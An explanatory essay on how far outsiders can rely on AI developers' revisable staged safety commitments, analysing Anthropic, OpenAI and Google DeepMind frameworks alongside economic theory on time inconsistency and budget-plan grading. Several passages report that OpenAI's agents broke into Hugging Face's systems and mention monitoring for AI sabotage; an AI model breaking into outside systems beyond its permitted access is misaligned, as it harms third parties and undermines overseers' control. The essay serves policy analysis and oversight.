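# How far to rely on AI developers' staged safety commitments when the commitments can be revised

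## What staged safety commitments are and what it means to believe them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about safety measures they have not yet taken. Some of these promises fall due when a model becomes dangerous enough, others on a calendar date. A promise whose parts fall due at different times is a staged commitment. The developer can revise the commitment before it has to keep it, and developers often do. In the meantime, other people have to decide how far to rely on it. A legislator must decide this session whether to propose a law, and an engineer with a job offer must answer by Friday.

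### Safety frameworks and how they spread

Most staged commitments sit in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for and guard against severe risks from its most capable models. These frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic first tried it out in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework.

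Also in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, summarizes the core of the agreement as a commitment by each company to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. These frameworks would contain the companies' own commitments. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, but some signatories still did not.

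METR compared the twelve frameworks. All of them describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine state conditions under which the company would halt a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. All twelve also say that the company will update the policy, so revising a framework does not in itself breach it.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still describes its own that way. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI rules back to these frameworks. OpenAI now keeps a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

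The dates below come from the developers' own texts and version lists: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and its successor, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | Framework | First version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, September 19, 2023 | 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
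| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 18, 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 17, 2024 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |

Anyone relying on one of these texts should check the developer's site again, because the right-hand column goes out of date quickly. Anthropic put five versions into force between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 without a press release, so a reader who followed only the company's announcements would have missed it. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the only one of the company's four versions released that way. OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework just as its new model, Astra, came close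 to one of the danger thresholds.

### Thresholds and dates

A threshold commitment is a promise to apply a safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to the 2025 text, as quoted by METR, OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model at the Critical level requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

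For more than a year the Critical part of that promise did not apply, because OpenAI had rated no model Critical. It first applied on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two months later OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

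A dated goal is a stated safety result with a target date. Anthropic publishes its dated goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One concerned red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find the holes. Anthropic already paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method by January 1, 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. In the policy itself, Anthropic says such goals are "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will "openly grade" its progress.

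Unlike a dated goal, a threshold commitment comes due only when the developer finds that the threshold has been met. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it treats as met if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10, 2026, the company stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A technical report on its newest released model, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but they show how much judgement goes into deciding that a commitment has come due.

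If crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a halt, the developer also has a reason not to declare it crossed. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used this argument when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

### Ambition, precision and likelihood

Two people can disagree about whether a commitment is "strong" without disagreeing about any fact, because the word can refer to three properties. Ambition is how far the promised result goes beyond present practice. Precision is whether two fair-minded readers, looking at the same evidence later, would agree on whether the developer had kept the promise. Likelihood is the chance that the developer will keep it.

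Anthropic's documents contain examples of almost every mixture. The red-teaming goal was ambitious and precise, since it specified the opponent to beat, and Anthropic said it had only "moderate confidence" in reaching it. Another goal, to finish an internal report on data retention by April 1, 2026, was just as precise but far more modest, and Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting it. Anthropic also says in the policy that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce AI risk, which is ambitious but too vague to score.

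The most ambitious measures in the policy are recommendations for the whole industry, not promises by Anthropic. At the policy's higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to keep even state-backed attackers from stealing a model, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. A reader who skims the table of safeguards may credit Anthropic with commitments it has not made.

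A precise commitment makes lapses easier to see, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will keep it. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The disclosure remains on its page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", the delay would not have been visible.

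### The credibility weight

Likelihood is the property a recipient most needs to estimate, and it helps to put a number on it. Let the credibility weight, w, be the share of a promised change, from 0 to 1, that someone expects to happen because of the promise:

expected result = w × promised result + (1 − w) × result expected without the promise

This is a bookkeeping device and makes no claim about how developers behave. Its use is that it forces three separate estimates into the open. Rearranged, it gives the weight directly:

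w = (expected result − result without the promise) ÷ (promised result − result without the promise)

Suppose a developer promises that by the end of next year it will monitor every AI system it runs internally. A recipient thinks that without the promise the developer would monitor 20% of them. After reading the promise and looking at the company's record, she expects it to monitor 60%. The promised change is 80 percentage points, from 20 to 100, and the change she expects is 40 points, from 20 to 60. So the weight, w, is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5, and the discount, 1 − w, is also 0.5.

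Twenty of the 60 points she expects would have come without the promise, so it would be a mistake to say that she expects the developer to deliver 60% of its promise. The estimate of what would have happened anyway matters a great deal, and it is also the hardest to make, because nobody can observe that outcome once the developer has promised. If she raises that estimate from 20% to 50% and still expects 60%, the promise accounts for 10 points out of a possible 50, and w falls to 0.2.

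A promise to do what the developer would have done anyway changes nothing, even though the developer will keep it perfectly. If the developer was going to monitor every system regardless, the promised result and the result without the promise are both 100%, so the formula gives 100% for any value of w.

One commitment in Anthropic's policy needs this test. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions from those filters, and security measures. These protections were already in place when Anthropic wrote the commitment, so the promise adds nothing if the company would have kept them anyway. It may add a good deal if competition would otherwise have weakened them, but the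 wording doesn't show whether that would have happened.

Events after a promise is made can also lead a developer to do more than it otherwise would have, even without the promise. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it now monitors all internal deployments in which its frontier models use tools. It links the change to a July incident in which its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a developer had promised such monitoring in the spring, someone judging the promise's effect would be tempted to credit it with a change that the incident caused.

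The formula also works for promises to stop, where the outcome is yes or no, if it is applied to the probability of stopping. Suppose a developer promises to halt training if its safeguards prove inadequate. A recipient puts the chance of a halt at 10% without the promise and 28% with it. A fully credible promise would raise the chance to 100%, so w is 18 points out of a possible 90, or 0.2. The starting figure should probably not be zero, because a developer may pause without having promised to. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, but in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

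Giving the pause pledge little weight also helps explain why Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics when it was dropped. They thought losing it made dangerous releases more likely, but they had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they saw little to lose. Someone who had taken the pledge at face value had much more to lose.

### Who relies on the promises

A recipient is anyone who bases a decision on a commitment. Regulators and legislators, the most obvious recipients, choose between writing a detailed rule and leaving the matter to the developer's own framework. Some laws combine the two. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer in California must publish and comply with a framework that it writes itself. If legislators set w too high, they leave a gap in the law, and if they set it too low, they may use scarce political effort to require what the company was about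 to do anyway.

Customers decide whether to build on a model and what data to send it. Many of Anthropic's customers have an arrangement under which the company keeps none of their data, but in May 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was reworking its retention practices for certain future models on safety grounds. A law firm with confidential files has to judge whether that change will happen, and the firm could be worse off if Anthropic keeps this safety promise. Investors deciding what a share is worth are in a similar position, because a developer that keeps a promise to halt may give up revenue.

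Employees decide whether to join, stay or raise an alarm. They often know more than the others do. Anthropic, for example, has committed to showing its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of its staff, while the public may get a redacted version.

Rival developers use each other's commitments to decide whether they can be careful without falling too far behind. Anthropic relies on such promises as well as making them, since some of its own commitments apply only where it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. If it puts little weight on its rivals' promises, these conditional commitments of its own never come into force, and the rivals may be making the same calculation about Anthropic.

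Recipients who agree on w can still have good reason to act differently. In the monitoring example, an expected 60% could mean that the developer will almost certainly get halfway from 20% to 100%, or that it is equally likely to reach full monitoring or stay at 20%. Both give w = 0.5. An investor averaging over many companies can treat the two cases alike. A regulator who believes that one unmonitored system is enough to cause a disaster cannot, because full monitoring is very unlikely in the first case and has an even chance in the second.

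## Establishing what a developer has promised

The credibility weight compares what a recipient expects with what the developer promised, so misreading the promise makes the weight wrong too. In the monitoring example, the developer promised to cover every internal system. If it had said only that it aimed to expand its monitoring, the recipient would have had no promised figure to put into the formula.

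Readers can easily misjudge what a developer has promised, because a page of a safety framework can mix promises with forecasts, plans, advice to other companies and descriptions of current practice, often in the same confident future tense. They can avoid this by going through the text one sentence at a time and recording the same seven things about each.

### Seven entries for each sentence

1. The actor, meaning who has to do it. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry begin "A frontier developer should", which commits no company in particular.
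2. The action. Publishing a report about a risk is a different action from reducing the risk.
3. The trigger or date. If the trigger contains a defined term, look up the definition, which may be many pages away.
4. The observable result: what someone outside the company would see if the developer kept the promise, and what they would see if it didn't.
5. The strength of the verb. "Will" and "require" commit the developer to a result, "aim to" and "strive to" commit it to an effort, and "may" and "could" commit it to nothing.
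6. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the developer has done enough.
7. The terms on which the developer may change the text, including who must approve the change and how much notice the public gets.

It helps if two people do this separately. If their entries differ, the provision is imprecise, and they learn that before anyone has to argue about whether the developer kept it.

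The table codes two provisions from Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) and two from OpenAI's framework (version 2). Risk Reports are Anthropic's regular public accounts of how dangerous its models are. The Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees Anthropic alongside its board.

| | Anthropic: Risk Reports | Anthropic: delay when ahead | OpenAI: outside testing | OpenAI: Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
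| Words | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties" | "halt further development" |
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, by implication |
| Action | Publish a report | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Have outsiders test a model's capabilities | Stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
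| Trigger or date | Every three to six months | A "highly capable" model exists or is imminent, and no competitor will soon have one | OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted | A model reaches the Critical level |
| Observable result | A dated public report, with redactions | A delay, if Anthropic announces it | None specified | A halt, visible mainly to staff |
| Verb | "Will" | "Will", softened by "as needed" | "Will", after "if we deem" | A command, in a column of "guidelines" |
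| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | Anthropic, with nobody named in the sentence | OpenAI | The CEO or a delegate, on advice from a safety group |
| Terms of change | The board approves after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect | Same | The safety group recommends and the CEO or a delegate decides | Same |

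The Risk Report provision is the easiest to verify, because anyone can check whether the reports are published on schedule. But it commits Anthropic only to describing risks, so Anthropic could keep the promise even as the risks grew.

OpenAI's promise of outside testing uses a strong verb but commits the company to very little. It applies only if OpenAI judges that deeper testing is warranted and the testing is available and feasible. If no outside test takes place, the public can't tell whether OpenAI broke its promise or never owed a test.

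The halt at the Critical level is the most ambitious of the four commitments and the oddest to code. Read literally, the halt would end as soon as OpenAI had written down what adequate safeguards would be. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. Someone who coded only the sentence that states the halt might think the promise either stricter or weaker than it is.

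That leaves the question of what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the panel's members, makes the final decision and can decide without the panel. The board may reverse the decision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a little harsh for the halt, because stopping development is a definite act. It is fair for "sufficiently minimize", because two honest readers could apply the phrase to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

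### Soft verbs, goals and redactions

Readers are most likely to overlook the verb "expect to", which marks a forecast rather than a promise. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The April 2025 text was still the newest version when OpenAI gave Astra that rating. Anyone who had coded the sentence as a promise would now record a breach, but the correct entry is that the forecast was wrong.

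A developer can also use "will" to promise an attempt rather than a result. Anthropic says it "will strive to avoid" lowering its dated goals simply because it cannot reach them. This promises only an effort, and "simply because" allows a revision made only partly for that reason. The policy also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its formal commitments don't cover. This may well be sincere, but a company can strongly consider pausing and then decide not to.

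Mistaking a goal for a commitment is harder to avoid, because the same item can be worded as a commitment in one place and a goal in another. Anthropic's table of danger thresholds lists its red-teaming target under the words "We will", but the Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the same target as a dated goal, which is not a hard commitment. According to a footnote, that column of the table only summarizes material from other sections and documents. It is therefore safer to classify each item by its original source, which makes the red-teaming target a goal.

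Detail can mislead in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it was planning for more dangerous models. It listed four layers of protection against misuse and seventeen security measures, including fake model weights (the files that make up a trained model) to bait thieves. Near the top, Anthropic called all of these "non-binding descriptions", but a reader who missed that sentence could easily take them for obligations.

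Redactions limit what a recipient can observe. Anthropic lists four reasons for cutting material from a public Risk Report, including trade secrets and legal duties, and adds that there may be others. Since July 2026 it has promised to disclose that each cut exists. OpenAI says it may redact or summarize its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety, and does not promise to mark the cuts. Anthropic also publishes the Roadmap in redacted form, so outsiders may not see all the goals.

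Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. But the company's own officers, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. The Trust can also ask for an outside review in other cases.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented all its safeguards as steps it would take itself, with an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. All the commitments were therefore conditional in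 principle. Many readers still took the pledge to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression".

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separated its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the industry. It promises to argue for those recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone. Missing one of the Roadmap's public goals does not breach the policy.

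The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself matters at the threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the company or government that relies on them. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For its own systems, it plans to describe in its Risk Reports what they can do, how it monitors them and how large the risk is. It also expects to meet the recommendation, "although we cannot make guarantees". Anyone who needs the strong argument therefore has only Anthropic's forecast that it will make one, along with its promise of a report.

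Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also changed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what rivals are doing, which it says will be true in many cases. The old policy would then have kept the strong safeguards in force, while the new one only recommends them.

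Williams and Freund still came to support the new arrangement because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company won't follow in practice. The arrangement also makes the policy easier to code. They think Anthropic could have committed itself to more without much added burden, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a provision that lets a developer relax a safeguard because of what rivals do. Anthropic's current version works mostly in reverse, by saying when rivals' behaviour would make it do more, and it covers three situations:

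- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
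- A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will then make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither duty to delay applies in a close race where one serious rival is careless or merely secretive, which is probably the most likely case and the one that worries people most. But if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, its policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report. The report must also explain how the comparison with competitors factored into the decision.

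OpenAI's clause is more conventional. If another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in that capability area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement gives outsiders something to look for. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk already present from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has not committed to announcing anything at that step.

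Google DeepMind's clause was looser in the 2025 version of its framework. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model counted as critical, the level at which Meta would stop development, only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. Meta's model might therefore never count as critical if a rival's model already made the same scenario possible. Either clause may have changed since.

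The case for such clauses is that people can switch models. If a would-be poisoner can choose between two equally capable models and one has no safeguards, strict safeguards on the other will do little except change which one he uses. Anthropic adds that a developer that pauses while others continue loses its ability to do safety research and leaves the least careful companies to set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but say that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

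The substitution argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own systems. A rival's lax containment would not have made the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents any less harmful. In such cases, one developer's restraint completely removes one source of risk. A clause limited to misuse by outsiders would fit the argument better than one covering every kind of safeguard. OpenAI's first condition should exclude the bad cases if the company applies it strictly, but OpenAI also judges whether it has done so.

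The main objection to competitor clauses is that each developer's slip lowers the standard for the rest. Suppose five developers each allow themselves any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk already in the world. After two releases each, the risk could be about 1.63 times its starting level (1.05^10), even though no developer broke a rule and every release looked minor when it was approved. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer that slipped would slow this process, but the least careful developer would still influence how far the others could go.

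Williams and Freund argue that keeping the pause pledge and using the exception to avoid pausing would also have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Outsiders would have trouble disproving such a claim because rivals' safeguards are partly secret.

### Scoring whole frameworks

Few recipients have time to code twelve frameworks, but SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, has done something similar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

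Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers also calculated the score a hypothetical company would get by adopting the best practice found for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
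| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because they compare AI companies with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The 54% is harder to dismiss because each practice behind it is already a commitment in at least one AI company's framework. That makes it difficult for the other companies to call any of these practices impractical, but it doesn't prove that one company could carry out all of them at once.

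Some of the weakest results concern the frameworks' wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

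Other researchers have proposed simpler scales. According to Stelling and colleagues, a 2024 rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, and another by Titus has nine, but neither paper applied its criteria to actual frameworks. A short rubric is quicker to use and easier to explain, but a heading such as "robustness" leaves each grader to decide what would satisfy it. SaferAI's finer criteria leave less room for subjective judgement, though they don't eliminate it, and its published reasoning lets readers dispute particular scores.

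The study scores documents, so Anthropic's 34% is not the share of its promises that it keeps and is unsuitable as a credibility weight. A company's practice may be better or worse than its text. The study also records whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could raise its score by writing more. Several of the texts have since changed. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy that scored 34% in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has also issued a new version. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification, so the old scores may no longer hold.

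## How budget analysts test multi-year plans

SaferAI grades what developers have written, but its scores don't measure how much of it they will do. Governments have faced the same problem for much longer. A finance ministry typically publishes plans for several years of tax, spending and borrowing, replaces them every year, and hopes that voters and lenders will rely on them in the meantime. Economists have explained why even a sincere government may abandon such a plan, and budget analysts have routine methods for measuring how much of a plan came true.

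### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had bound itself in advance. This happens because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, the policy that was best to announce may no longer be the best to carry out. Economists call this time inconsistency. The committee that awarded the pair the Nobel Prize (2004), partly for this paper, describes it as a problem for many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy.

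Patents are one of Kydland and Prescott's examples. In an illustration with invented numbers, an inventor can spend 10 on research that will produce a new drug. With a patent, she earns 15 from the drug, and the public gains 20 after paying her prices. Without a patent, anyone can copy the drug, so she earns nothing and the public gains 40.

| | Inventor | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
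| Research, and the government honours the patent | 15 − 10 = 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Research, and the government cancels the patent | −10 | 40 | 30 |

1. Before the research starts, the government does best to promise a patent, because a total of 25 is better than 0.
2. The inventor believes the promise and spends her 10.
3. The drug now exists and the 10 has gone, whatever the government does. Cancelling the patent would raise the total from 25 to 30.
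4. An inventor who sees this coming expects to lose 10, so she does no research and the total is 0.

A government that always does what is best at the time therefore gets 0, and one that can't break its promises gets 25. Nothing unexpected happened between the first step and the third, and the government cared about the public throughout.

The general result compares two ways of choosing a later policy. When the time comes, the government takes people's earlier decisions as fixed. When it first makes the plan, it also has to count the effect of the later policy on those decisions. If S is the result for society, π₂ the later policy, and x₁ and x₂ people's earlier and later decisions, the extra term is

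∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how much the expected policy changes what people do early, and the bracket measures how much those early actions affect the result. If either is zero, the government has no reason to depart from its plan. In the patent example neither is zero, because the inventor's decision depends entirely on the patent and the drug wouldn't exist without her.

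A developer's promise to halt at a danger threshold can work the same way. Suppose a legislature drops a bill because of such a promise. When the model reaches the threshold, the developer has already benefited from the promise, and halting would cost it revenue. It still has some reason to keep its word, because legislators can revive the bill and will remember what happened. That reason is stronger if the developer expects to need their trust again.

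Kydland and Prescott say the case for rules doesn't rest on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. So a recipient can't conclude that a company's leaders will keep a promise just because they mean well. Unlike Kydland and Prescott's public-spirited government, a company also has shareholders to satisfy.

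A government may also change a plan because it has learned something new. If it learns that the drug is dangerous, for example, it should cancel the patent. In a pure case of time inconsistency, it changes the plan without having learned anything new. Anyone judging a revision therefore needs to know what the government or developer has learned since making the promise.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and say the rules should be slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that Congress could pass fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Anthropic, by comparison, has to publish a changed policy no later than the day it takes effect.

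### Rolling plans and how they postpone the hard year

The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *Medium term fiscal and budget frameworks* distinguishes medium-term fiscal frameworks from medium-term budget frameworks, which governments often publish together. A fiscal framework sets targets for totals such as debt and the deficit, and a budget framework is the set of procedures that turns those targets into annual budgets, usually through spending ceilings.

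A binding ceiling is a limit that a ministry must respect when it draws up its budget for the year in question. An indicative ceiling is closer to a forecast, and the finance ministry can replace it when the year arrives. The OECD's *Set clear fiscal objectives* similarly distinguishes a fiscal rule, which is a lasting numerical limit that usually rests on legislation, from a fiscal objective, which has political backing but no legal force. Anthropic's dated goals are more like fiscal objectives.

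Plans also differ in whether their end date moves. A fixed plan covers named years and then ends. With a rolling plan, the government each year drops the year just finished and adds a new one at the end. Suppose a rule says that the deficit must be on course to fall to 2% of GDP by the third year of the plan.

| Plan published in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
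| Year 1 | 4% | 4% | 2% | | |
| Year 2 | | 4% | 4% | 2% | |
| Year 3 | | | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| What happened | 4% | 4% | 4% | | |

Every one of these plans obeys the rule, but the deficit never falls because each new plan puts the cuts two years away. The government can keep doing this indefinitely.

Britain's binding rule in March 2024 was of this kind. It required official forecasts to show debt falling as a share of GDP in five years' time. The Institute for Government (2024) pointed out that a government could comply without debt ever falling, by announcing "temporary" giveaways now and tighter policy later. The IFS, a British research institute that studies public finances, says governments using such targets have rarely if ever delivered the tightening they promised.

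The economics blog Mainly Macro concedes that no one can ever say for certain that the government has hit or missed a rolling target, but still prefers rolling targets to those with a fixed date. If a recession strikes in the final year of a fixed-date target, the government must either make sudden cuts at the worst time or miss the target for a good reason. A rolling target avoids this problem, but makes failure almost impossible to see unless someone keeps the old plans.

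Another way to deal with shocks is an escape clause, which suspends a rule under conditions stated in advance and ideally sets out how to return to it. A 2023 paper for the OECD's committee of budget officials recommends strict multi-year ceilings with some flexibility "under clearly defined conditions". Some governments have correction mechanisms for returning to the rule. An IMF article republished by interest.co.nz describes one in which stricter measures apply step by step as debt nears a critical level.

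OpenAI's competitor clause only partly meets this standard for an escape clause, because it sets conditions for lowering a safeguard but no point at which the stricter one returns.

### PEFA's grades

Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA) is an international programme that grades how well governments manage public money. PEFA (2025) counts 750 assessments completed between 2005 and 2024. Three of the programme's tests compare a government's approved annual budget with the outturn, meaning what actually happened. To earn a given grade, the government has to keep the outturn within that grade's allowed range around the budget in at least two of the last three years.

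| Grade | Total spending as a share of budget | Total revenue as a share of budget | Spending moved between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95–105% | 97–106% | Under 5% |
| B | 90–110% | 94–112% | Under 10% |
| C | 85–115% | 92–116% | Under 15% |
| D | Outside these bands | Outside these bands | 15% or more |

The revenue bands are lopsided because PEFA considers a shortfall more harmful than a windfall. The last column catches governments that hit their total but spend the money differently from how they planned. If a government budgets 50 for health and 50 for defence, then spends 40 on health and 60 on defence, it has spent 100% of its budget, which earns an A in the first column. But the two differences of 10 add up to 20% of the budget, which earns a D in the last. PEFA also gives an A for contingency spending only if the amount charged to the contingency fund averages below 3%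 of the budget, because a large unallocated reserve would make the rest of the budget less meaningful.

Assessors follow some rules that would be useful well outside public finance. The PEFA handbook requires them to compare the outturn with the budget the legislature originally approved and ignore any supplementary budget passed later. Otherwise a government could improve its grade by revising the budget late in the year. Assessors may use accounts that are still awaiting audit, but should treat the result as preliminary if they have no good reason to trust the figures. The handbook also encourages them to explain why the budget and the outturn differ, and to make clear whether the explanation is the government's or their own.

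PEFA's tolerance for one bad year in three is more debatable. It exists because wars and recessions happen, but PEFA's *PI-1. Aggregate expenditure outturn* says the cause doesn't affect the grade, so a government can have one bad year through poor discipline without being marked down. Ignoring the cause makes the grade quick to calculate and hard to dispute, but it also makes the grade very weak evidence of good faith.

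### Reconciliation tables

PEFA grades multi-year plans in a different way. Here the assessor checks whether the government has explained how it got from last year's plan to this year's. In PEFA's *PI-16. Medium-term perspective in expenditure budgeting*, the grades are:

- A: the budget documents explain all changes to spending estimates between the two plans, ministry by ministry.
- B: they explain most changes, ministry by ministry, between the second year of the old plan and the first year of the new one. Both are the same calendar year.
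- C: they explain some of the changes for that year, for total spending only.
- D: anything less.

The handbook's guidance for this test, PEFA's *Dimension 16.3. Timing, coverage and data requirements*, asks for an explanation and a figure for every difference, and suggests setting them out in a table. Analysts call this a reconciliation table. PEFA's *Dimension 14.2. Scoring* includes an invented example covering several budgets. Following the spending planned for a single year, 2018, through the three budgets gives this:

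| | Planned spending for 2018 |
|---|---|
| In the 2016 budget | 90 |
| Changes made in the 2017 budget | +12 |
| In the 2017 budget | 102 |
| Effect of the 2017 supplementary estimates | 0 |
| Wage and price increases | +2 |
| New spending decisions | +3 |
| In the 2018 budget | 107 |

The table is useful because it has to add up. If the government had explained only the wage and price increases, a reader would see that 3 units were missing and could ask about them. A reader who follows the same year through all three budgets can also see that the plan has grown by 17 units, or nearly a fifth, which someone comparing only the last two would miss.

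A government could abandon every figure from last year's plan and still get an A on this test by explaining each change. PEFA tests whether each plan builds on the one before, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the government kept to its plan.

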